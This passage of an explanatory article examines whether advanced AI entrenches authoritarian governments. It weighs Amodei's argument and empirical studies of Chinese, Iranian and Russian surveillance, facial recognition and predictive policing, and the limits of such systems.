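# Authoritarian governments and advanced AI: whether the technology entrenches autocrats, and whether their use of it is the main danger

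## What is claimed about authoritarian governments and AI

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy think the greatest danger of advanced AI is how authoritarian states would use it. They fear that dictators will use it to crush opposition permanently, and perhaps to dominate other countries. Others think this danger is exaggerated, or real but smaller than the danger of AI escaping human control. Most of the alarming conclusions depend both on decades of political science research into why dictatorships survive or fall and on forecasts about AI, which are much newer and much less certain.

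An autocracy, or authoritarian government, is one that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections and that no independent court or legislature effectively checks. Totalitarianism is a form of autocracy that tries to control private life and thought as well as political activity. Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China are the standard examples. Regime type means the kind of government a state has, as distinct from the nation or people it governs. Portugal, for example, remained the same nation when its regime type changed after the revolution of 1974.

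### How researchers rate regimes

Two organisations publish the ratings that most writers use. One is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg and which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. Half of the index covers elections and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. The other half covers whether courts, the legislature and the law restrain the executive.

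A companion scheme, Regimes of the World, uses the same data to sort countries into four classes. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but the elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have effective checks on the executive and equality before the law.

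In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the American nonprofit Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. It then weights the two totals equally to rate the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

The latest V-Dem figures are from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), and the latest Freedom House scores are from *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (Freedom House, 2026). Both cover 2025.

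| Country | Liberal Democracy Index in Nord and colleagues (0 to 1) | Rank among 179 | Regimes of the World class | Score from Freedom House (0 to 100) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.04 | 171 | Closed autocracy | 9 | Not Free |
| Russia | 0.06 | 162 | Electoral autocracy | 12 | Not Free |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | Electoral democracy | 81 | Free |

V-Dem puts China and Russia in different classes because Russia still holds multiparty elections. Their scores for restraint of the executive are nearly equal, at 0.14 for China and 0.15 for Russia, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores may be more relevant than the classes to what a ruler could do with AI, because they concern whether anyone in the country could stop him.

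V-Dem's index for the United States fell by about a quarter in one year, from 0.75 for 2024, and the country lost its status as a liberal democracy. According to Pew Research Center, V-Dem's measures of legislative and judicial constraint on the president fell to their lowest in over a century. Freedom House recorded a much smaller decline of 3 points. Both organisations still count the country as a democracy.

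In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between these classes arbitrary and some of the report's language inflated. Autocracy is also a very broad category. The 92 autocracies that Nord and colleagues count are home to 74% of the world's population and include Singapore and India as well as North Korea. Hardly anyone who warns about AI and autocracy has all 92 in mind. Neither scale has a separate class for totalitarian states, the kind of regime the warnings usually describe.

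### Four separate claims

Writers on the subject often run together four claims that need different evidence:

- AI makes autocracies last longer.
- Autocracies will use AI to harm their own people.
- Autocracies will use AI against other countries.
- These dangers outrank all others from AI.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A government could jail thousands of people because of a bad algorithm, then fall because the arrests enraged citizens who had stayed out of politics. A ruler could become harder to remove while treating his subjects no worse than before. A state that represses ruthlessly at home may have no hostile intentions toward its neighbours. The claim that these dangers outrank all others is a comparison, so evidence about autocracies cannot establish it alone. It also requires some estimate of what else could go wrong: terrorists with AI-designed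 pathogens, economic upheaval, and loss of control, which means AI systems acting against the intentions of everyone who built or runs them.

The claim that AI entrenches autocrats, or helps them last longer, means that it lowers the chance of a ruler or regime losing power in a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a constant 5% risk of falling each year. It will last 20 years on average and has about an 8% chance of surviving for 50. If AI halves the yearly risk, the average doubles to 40 years and the chance of reaching 50 rises to about 28%. That would be a serious loss for the people living under the regime, who might otherwise have seen it end.

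An autocracy that AI had made somewhat more durable would still be a long way from lock-in, a political order so stable that it could last for centuries or without limit. To have an even chance of surviving a thousand years, a regime would have to keep its yearly risk of falling to about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, on average across every succession, famine and lost war. Researchers might be able to establish that AI helps autocrats somewhat, but that finding would lend only modest support to the idea that AI could make an autocracy permanent.

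The two claims about harm, at home and abroad, concern state use, meaning a government's deliberate use of AI against its own population or other states, whereas AI could entrench a ruler without anyone intending it. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and have to keep enough of them content. If machines take over the work, those people lose leverage over the ruler. For example, a ministry might automate its tax offices to save money, and the ruler would then need the cooperation of fewer people.

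State use of AI and entrenchment by AI require different evidence. State use leaves traces such as procurement contracts, arrests and leaked manuals. Entrenchment shows up only in how long regimes last compared with how long they would have lasted without AI, and a few years of data are little help in estimating that. The two problems also need different remedies. A ban on mass surveillance, if anyone could enforce it, would stop one use of AI, but rulers could still replace officials with AI and no longer need their consent.

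### How the argument developed

People feared permanent dictatorship before today's AI existed. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treated such a dictatorship as a global catastrophe on a par with nuclear war and engineered plagues. He started from the observation, which he had sketched on Econlib's blog (2005), that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

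Caplan argued that new technology or a world government could remove two weaknesses of these regimes: succession and the example of freer countries outside. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last a thousand or more, at 5%, a figure he repeated at Econlib (2008) and described as a guess. He warned that people who want a world government to manage other catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for a greater one. His chapter still informs *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

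In a 2018 *Atlantic* essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari proposed a reason AI might favor dictatorships. Those of the twentieth century tried to gather all information in one place but could not process it. He argued that AI might turn that handicap into an advantage, because it works better the more data it has. Two years later, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argued in *The Digital Dictators*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that digital tools were helping existing dictatorships survive, contrary to the earlier hope that the internet would bring them down.

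In *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith suggests that the same technologies may bring order to autocracies and chaos to democracies. He concedes that it is far too early to know whether the pattern will last, noting that the printing press had quite different effects in 1580 and in 1980.

From 2024 the argument shifted to a race for advanced AI. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI’s Most Dangerous Secrets?* recalls his forecast that machines would be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade, and his view that this was the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company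 Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that authoritarian governments might use AI to repress their citizens in ways that would make reform or overthrow extremely difficult.

Hal Brands, a scholar of American strategy who wrote *America's Superintelligence Dilemma* (2026), views the issue in terms of great-power rivalry. In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025), he writes that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. According to Al Jazeera's *معركة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. كيف تحافظ أمريكا على مكانتها كقوة عظمى؟*, he also wrote in a 2026 *Washington Post* article that China could win over developing countries with cheaper models even if American models remained the best.

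Caplan feared concentrated global power, including power that well-meaning people had built for protection. Later writers mostly fear that the wrong country will get ahead, and the natural response is for the right countries to get ahead first. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with a dominant position in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Someone persuaded by Caplan would at least want to know what would restrain that coalition.

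### Amodei's four tools

The fullest recent statement of the argument is the third section of Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. It concerns what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His company sells AI to governments and competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in some of what he recommends. That interest does not make his premises false, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

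Amodei names four tools that he expects to favour autocracies. One is fully autonomous weapons. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by AI and coordinated by a stronger AI elsewhere. Such a force might defeat any army in the world, and might also follow every citizen around at home. He worries most that a handful of people could command and operate it without relying on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

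Amodei thinks a sufficiently strong AI system could break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. A government could use this surveillance to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, and break up pockets of disloyalty before they grow.

On propaganda, he extrapolates from people who have fallen in love with today's chatbots or developed delusions while using them. He suggests that a personal AI agent that had known someone for years could have a much stronger influence, and might in effect brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology its owner chose. This is the most speculative of the four, because lonely users' attachment to chatbots they sought out is weak evidence of what a distrusted government could achieve with one it imposed.

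Strategic advice is the least visible tool AI would give an autocrat. An AI adviser, or "virtual Bismarck" after the Prussian statesman, would produce better plans for diplomacy, war, research and the economy, and would help the ruler make better use of drones, surveillance and propaganda.

Amodei objects to some of the four more than others. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defence, and he wants democracies to have good strategic advice. But he considers it illegitimate for any government, including a democracy, to use mass surveillance or mass propaganda on its own population.

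### The premises and the conclusion

The essay can be set out as a formal argument, though it is not written as one. Premises marked "empirical" concern the past or present, and researchers can check them now, while those marked "forecast" concern what AI will be able to do.

1. Powerful AI has a decent chance of arriving within one or two years, and a very strong chance within a few. (Forecast.)
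2. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. (Empirical.)
3. Powerful AI, through the four tools, would free autocrats from those limits. (Forecast.)
4. A state that alone possessed powerful AI could overpower the others, possibly even those with nuclear weapons. (Forecast.)
5. Only comparably powerful AI could defend against it. (Forecast.)
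6. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. (Partly empirical: AI already writes much of Anthropic's code. That a lead will therefore grow is a forecast.)
7. China has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, and only the United States is ahead of it in AI. (Empirical.)
8. Even if several powers kept each other in check, each could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. (Forecast.)

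Some conclude that preventing AI-enabled autocracy should be among the world's highest priorities, and above all that no authoritarian country should be the first to develop AI that improves itself.

Six of the eight premises are forecasts in whole or in part, which is unavoidable to some degree in any argument about a future technology. Evidence about present-day surveillance in China therefore supports the conclusion only indirectly. Amodei acknowledges the uncertainty, writing that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

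The list contains two arguments. One concerns life inside autocracies and needs only premises 1, 2, 3 and 8. It would hold even if China never caught up with the United States, provided its government eventually got powerful AI of some kind. The other concerns conquest or domination and depends on premises 4 to 7. Only the second argument makes winning the race urgent, and it underlies Amodei's call to stop selling advanced chips to China. If premise 8 is right, winning the race would protect Americans and Taiwanese from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, but it would leave people in China no better off unless the winners also found a way to restrain the CCP at home.

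Critics have mostly criticized the argument about domination. In *The Race to What?*, a response to a later essay in which Amodei repeats the warning about a Chinese lead, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the warning more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. This is a fair challenge to premise 4, which Amodei supports largely by analogy to a war between humans and mice. That analogy fits an enormous gap in capability but is little help in judging a gap of six months.

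Whether the gap would become enormous depends on premise 6. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* holds that neither side is likely to gain a lead big enough for hegemony, because that would take a breakthrough the leader could keep to itself. Brands himself complains, in the article that Al Jazeera summarises, that China systematically imitates advanced American models. If so, a runaway advantage is harder to get. But a rival that copies last year's model may still fall behind if this year's model does most of the work of building the next. The question remains unsettled. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of human-level AI on competition between the United States and China has had comparatively little rigorous attention.

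Amodei also argues for acting even if the forecasts are doubtful. He allows that nuclear weapons might still deter an attacker with powerful AI, but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. This reasoning can justify action against an unlikely disaster, but it can't show that this disaster should come before others, because it also applies to loss of control or an engineered pandemic. Amodei thinks misuse of AI by established powers probably deserves substantially more worry than misuse by terrorists and other small groups, and he puts the CCP first on his list of dangerous actors. But the seizure of power is one of five kinds of risk in his essay, and loss of control is another. He doesn't say that authoritarian governments are the main danger of AI, and that conclusion would need a further premise.

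## How surveillance and prediction help a ruler suppress opposition

Most people who dislike an autocratic government never act on it. Before they can endanger the ruler, they have to learn that others agree with them, and someone has to organise them by choosing a time and place to act. A ruler who finds the organisers early may not need to frighten or buy off everyone else. Secret police have always looked for ringleaders, and Amodei fears an extreme version of this, in which a government could list its opponents and break up disloyalty before it grows. Computers have made the search for ringleaders much cheaper, and researchers have measured some of the results in China.

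### From data to arrest

Police first collect data, such as identity records, camera footage, travel bookings and online posts. They match the data to named people, so they can trace a face in a crowd or an anonymous post to an address. They then decide who to worry about, using either a fixed rule, such as "anyone who has protested before", or a statistical model that gives each person a risk score. Finally they intervene before anything has happened, perhaps with a warning, a cancelled ticket or an arrest.

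Surveillance and prediction can help a ruler suppress opposition without AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked local population databases into a national network and connected them to a list of residents whom the police considered a threat to stability. Hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices got identity-card scanners, and the system looked people up in the list. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) bought a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

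AI helps most clearly with identification. A card scanner works only where people have to show a card, whereas facial recognition can pick them out on the street without their cooperation. AI can also help with scoring. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) groups citywide facial-recognition networks with predictive "pre-crime" dashboards and lists "no human in the loop" among their shared features. That may be true of the software, but somebody still had to go to the station and stop the petitioner. The political scientist Jie Lian calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem" in an October 2026 article. According to the Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian*, he argues that a ruler's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey however much the cameras record.

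### Why targeted repression can be cheaper

Rulers can discourage protest by punishing people or by giving them benefits they could lose. Mass repression requires no information about individuals, but Xu notes that it can damage the economy, bring sanctions, split the elite and provoke the uprising it was meant to prevent. If a ruler instead tries to pay off known opponents one by one, neither side can trust the other, because the ruler can stop paying once the danger has passed and the opponent can take the money and protest anyway. Xu therefore expects most stable dictatorships to provide public services to everybody and arrest a few people.

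His theory divides opponents into moderates and radicals. Services such as clinics and pensions can satisfy the moderates, leaving the radicals too few to hold a large protest. But everyone receives these services, including people who would never have protested. Arresting the radicals costs less if the ruler knows who they are, but people hide their views from a government they fear. This is part of the dictator's information problem, the difficulty a feared ruler has in learning what subjects and officials really think and do.

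Whether targeted repression is cheaper than public benefits depends on how accurately the police identify opponents. To take an invented example, suppose a county of 500,000 people, about the Chinese average, has 50 radicals. Giving every resident a benefit worth 100 yuan costs 50 million yuan. If jailing someone costs 100,000 yuan, the county can lock up all 50 radicals for 5 million. But if only one arrest in twenty is correct, the police must jail 1,000 people to catch the 50, which costs 100 million and makes enemies of 950 other families. Repression is cheaper here only if more than one arrest in ten is correct. Better surveillance could raise accuracy above that level, and Xu predicts that a ruler will then arrest more people and spend less on public services.

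Xu tested the prediction by checking whether arrests and spending changed more in Chinese counties that completed their Golden Shield systems early than in the rest. About 40 prefectures (the administrative level above counties) had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical method.

He studied arrests using a later phase, which put surveillance cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. The increase remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

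Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, while education spending showed no clear change. Xu found that the losses were about 60% larger than the extra money for security. The two amounts should have been roughly equal if police budgets had only crowded out other spending, so the result fits his theory better.

Still, Xu's results don't prove that targeted repression saved the Chinese state money. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and local security budgets leave that cost out. Surveillance might therefore look nearly free to a county official even if the whole system costs more than it saves. The count of prisoners also depends on which cases human rights groups hear about. And Xu mostly measured the effects of databases and cameras, because police began adding facial recognition and AI only in the later stages of the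 project. His study is good evidence that information changes how a dictatorship treats its people, but it provides little evidence about what AI adds.

By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that police had perhaps already jailed most of the dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide, but he cannot determine from his data which explanation is right. The first would mean that surveillance had succeeded, and the second that its advantage had lasted only a few years.

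### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The best direct evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), who asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and whether the purchases help the companies that make it. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats (of a boycott, for example), from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 related to public security. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

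Police bought more AI after unrest. About 18 extra episodes of unrest in a prefecture (one standard deviation) went with roughly 0.7 more AI contracts the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police seem mostly to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

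The correlation between unrest and police purchases of facial recognition may not be causal. A factory closure, for example, might cause protests and separately lead a city to spend more on policing. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at differences in unrest caused by the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others around the country are protesting, but the storm itself probably wouldn't make the police buy facial recognition. If purchases still follow the part of unrest that weather explains, unrest is probably causing them.

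The economists let a statistical procedure choose among 18 weather measures and their combinations, including combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Their main estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends somewhat on how the procedure randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24. Weather can also affect purchases in other ways, for example if a bad storm hurts the local economy, but controlling for local output and government revenue barely changed the result.

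It is harder to establish whether the technology then reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most AI often have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that normally favours unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of accumulated AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. For example, if favourable weather would otherwise have brought eight more incidents, it would bring about six.

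Where police had AI and more cameras, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by about half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks, which makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more technology and less unrest. But cities did not get police AI at random, and the result is only weakly statistically significant in the simplest version of the test. It becomes somewhat stronger when the economists adjust for differences in population.

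The companies also benefited from these contracts. In the two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other government bodies, though exports were rare to begin with.

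The economists suggest that police data and revenue may have helped the firms develop products for other buyers. They describe a possible cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve AI. But the comparison with other government contracts provides weaker evidence about software than about exports. When the economists adjusted for the size of the firm and its contract, the extra output attributed to police work fell from about 10 products to 4, though they think this adjustment may remove part of the real effect. They also could not tell whether progress in facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

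The results are about facial recognition, and the contracts end in 2019, before general-purpose models could read a person's messages, summarise them and answer questions about them. Such models could make surveillance far more effective or overwhelm police with plausible mistakes, and evidence from facial recognition cannot settle which.

The findings of Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI helps with local control, which is one of several things a regime needs to survive. Reducing the weather's effect on protests by a quarter doesn't make the CCP a quarter less likely to fall. All the data come from China, where the CCP stayed in power throughout, and most of the incidents were probably no threat to it. Citizens may also use small protests to get problems fixed, so suppressing them could even leave a government facing larger grievances later. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding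 that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

### The calibration dilemma

Predicting which unknown citizen will organise a protest next month is much harder than the fairly simple task of recognising a wanted man on camera, and any system that attempts such predictions will make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that these mistakes create a dilemma for autocrats that better engineering cannot remove.

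A ruler faces a trade-off in setting the decision threshold, the risk score above which a prediction system flags a person or message. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect rulers to swing between strictness and leniency as each kind of error causes trouble in turn, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

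In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos imagines a system that finds 100 dangerous people but wrongly flags 100,000 others. Some of the 100,000 may turn against the regime because of how it treated them. He thinks that autocracy depends on people believing they will be left alone if they obey, and that false alarms destroy this belief.

The arithmetic behind this applies to any search for something rare. Let *p* be the share of people who are organisers, *d* the share of organisers whom the system detects, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, its false-alarm rate. Then

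share of flags that are correct = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Take a country with 1 billion adults, of whom 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 people, are organisers. A system that detects 90% of them finds 90,000 and misses 10,000. The number of innocent people it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
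|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 99,990 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90,000 | 9,999 | 90% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would put 10 million innocent people under suspicion. In the invented county, targeted repression was worthwhile for the ruler only if more than one arrest in ten was correct. A system with a 1% false-alarm rate would fall far short of that threshold, while one with a 0.01% rate would easily exceed it. Greater accuracy can therefore reduce the dilemma from a serious problem to a minor one, though it never eliminates it.

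Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's reversal of its zero-covid policy. For nearly three years local officials had enforced harsh lockdowns, under pressure from Beijing to meet its targets. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to remove. On 7 December, as economic and administrative strain also mounted, Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of the policy. In their terms, the state had set its threshold far too low, suffered a backlash and suddenly raised it. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* says the movement grew over months despite extensive surveillance and censorship.

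The episode shows that a heavily monitored population can still rebel and win a concession, but it's weaker evidence about political prediction. China's health-code apps were supposed to estimate exposure to a virus, though Racine's *The Far-reaching Implications of China’s AI-powered Surveillance State Post-COVID* counts one of them among the contact-tracing tools that use AI. A lockdown also confines everyone in a building, whatever their individual scores. People may have been protesting the policy more than its errors.

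Anastasopoulos' other example in the interview, the bank protests in Henan province, fits the theory even less well. Customers who had lost access to their savings found that their health codes marked them as covid risks, which kept them from travelling to protest. He counts these people as false positives, but by his own account officials used the false labels to stop the protest, so the fault lay with their abuse of the system and not with the threshold. The case does show that a population can become furious when it discovers such a trick.

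### How far better models help

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better model can reduce both, just as a better medical test can miss fewer cancers and give fewer healthy patients a false alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some error will remain, but their general argument doesn't establish whether it would be enough to endanger a ruler.

Rulers can also get a higher share of correct flags from the models they have by screening only people who are more likely to be organisers. Suppose the police apply the 1% system to a list of 1 million people with a record of protest or petitioning, of whom 1 in 20 is an organiser. It would correctly flag 45,000 people and wrongly flag 9,500, so about 83% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss every organiser without such a record.

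General-purpose models could also examine the 10 million files that a crude first search produces, which are too many for any police force to read. If this second check had the same error rates as the first, and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81,000 organisers and about 100,000 others, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because both checks would probably draw on the same records and repeat some of the same mistakes.

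A government also need not punish everyone on the list equally. It could quietly watch 10 million people and arrest only the 10,000 with the highest scores. Most of those watched would never know, and would have nothing to protest about. Xu similarly says that rulers have reason to keep repression out of sight. The calibration dilemma is most severe when a flag automatically leads to something people notice, such as detention or a travel ban.

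Citizens adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. A stronger model may break a code quickly, but it cannot analyse a conversation held in a kitchen with the phones left outside. If such precautions halved the detection rate in the 0.01% example, the system would miss 55,000 organisers, and only 31% of its flags would be correct. The precautions also hurt the opposition, because a group that hides well from the police is hard for potential supporters to find. Surveillance can therefore weaken a movement even when it fails to identify the members.

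Many people who go on to organise protests also show no sign of it beforehand. Someone who has never thought about politics may start a protest the day after a fire or a bank failure. A model can learn that such events make protests more likely in a city, but it may have little basis for predicting who will start one.

Local officials are another source of error. Beijing judges them partly on how stable their areas are, so they play down signs of trouble, as Anastasopoulos explains in Gultasli's interview. A model trained on their reports will reproduce their omissions. A more intelligent model helps only if it has other information showing that the reports are false.

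Mistakes in preventive repression are also hard to detect. If the police detain a woman because a model predicts she will organise a protest, and no protest follows, they cannot know whether they stopped her or she had no such plan. Honest customers blocked by a shop's fraud detector will complain, but prisoners have less chance to correct the record, and their interrogators may extract confessions that appear to confirm the prediction. The state could believe its false-alarm rate was 0.01% when it was 1%. This seems a more serious limit than any shortage of computing power, because an independent court could expose such errors and an autocracy by definition lacks one.

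A ruler may not need much accuracy if people believe the system works. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* describes Anastasopoulos and Lian's idea of the "panopticon bluff", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Researchers disagree about how long the effect of surveillance lasts. The abstract of a talk by Xu in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) suggests that digital surveillance discourages political participation, based on his experiments, a national survey and evidence from the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Xu expects such surveillance to spread without much resistance because it is unobtrusive. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan find that surveillance in China makes people more compliant, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their view of the risks.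 These findings could both be right, since following routine rules differs from joining a protest.

On balance, better models probably help rulers, and help them more against known opponents than unknown ones. They could make it much harder to lead a lasting opposition group, but would be less useful against sudden protests by people with no history of political activity, such as those in China in 2022.

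### Documented use in Xinjiang, Iran and Russia

Governments and companies have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and critics sometimes believe them. It helps to separate what the AI did from what police did with ordinary databases, informants and force.

The best-known predictive system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of the phone app that police use to send information to the platform and receive orders from it. Officers recorded details as personal as blood type. The platform flagged people for investigation if, for example, they used too much electricity or drove a car registered to someone else.

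The checks that Human Rights Watch could see in the app's code were mostly simple conditions of the form "if A, then investigate". The central system may have used something more sophisticated, but the app doesn't prove that it did. The evidence that police in the region bought facial recognition is firmer. Beraja and colleagues found Xinjiang contracts for it, nearly 40% of them from the provincial government. Their main estimates leave out provincial purchases, so they miss much of the purchasing in Xinjiang, where surveillance was most intense.

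In one week of June 2017 the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the China Cables. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps they called education and training centres and detained another 706 on criminal charges. Human Rights Watch (2020) later studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged the great majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

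This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the calibration dilemma. If Human Rights Watch is right, most of the flags were false alarms by any reasonable standard, yet the detentions did not cause a revolt that forced the government to back down. Xinjiang had an enormous police presence, and the errors harmed a minority with few powerful allies. The zero-covid restrictions, by contrast, affected everyone, including the urban majority whose work and goodwill the party needs. Perhaps false alarms threaten a ruler mainly when they affect people whose support he needs. The government may also have been indifferent to accuracy, because mass detention frightened the whole population whether or not each detainee was an opponent. AI made it faster to select detainees, but officials chose to build the camps, and guards ran them.

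In Iran, the documented targets of surveillance include women who refuse to cover their hair, which became an act of political defiance during the protests of 2022. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed facial-recognition software at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran to check whether women were obeying the hijab rules. It also described drones over Tehran and the south of the country, and an app called Nazer that police and approved members of the public use to report vehicles carrying unveiled women. The owner then gets a text message threatening to impound the car.

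Of these, the university system is the clear case of AI. As the mission describes Nazer, a person sees the woman and enters the number plate, and an ordinary database can then find the owner. A drone may also be just a flying camera that a police officer watches. Nazer may still be more oppressive than the university system, since it turns other citizens into informers and reaches every road in the country. The mission's findings show that Iran combines AI with older methods, but not that a model predicts who will become an opponent.

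Russia's use is closer to the mechanism Xu describes. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* covers a study of Sfera, which it describes as a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow Metro. According to the study, police have used it to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests. The system is convenient for commuters, and it lets police check passengers at every station without posting officers there. The AI only has to match faces to a list of people who have already protested, which is far easier than inferring people's views to find an unknown organiser among a billion adults.

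## What rulers learn from AI, and what citizens are told

The Moscow police can match a passenger's face to a list of past protesters, but their cameras do not show what the other passengers think of the government. Rulers have always struggled to find this out. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe explained that the more people fear a ruler, the less reason he has to believe their praise. Ministers and generals have as much reason to be guarded as anyone else. A ruler may therefore pay for loyalty he already has, or fail to notice that he has lost it.

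### Why regimes that look stable can fall suddenly

People who fear their government often express political views in public that they do not hold in private. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. It misleads other citizens as well as the ruler, because someone who hates the regime but hears only praise for it may think she is almost alone.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran imagined a society of ten people, each of whom will openly oppose the government once a certain percentage of the population does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever the others do, which puts open opposition at 10%. The next-lowest threshold is 20%, so nobody else joins.

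Suppose the police insult one of the two people whose threshold is 20, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, which brings the share protesting to 20%. The other person at 20 then joins, raising it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A small change in one person's feelings has started a revolution against a stable regime, though the two societies looked the same from outside until she acted.

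In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) gives East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as cases where quiet anger turned a crisis into a collapse. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Rulers want to know about public anger without letting citizens learn how many others share it. Farrell says this is why autocracies set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read.

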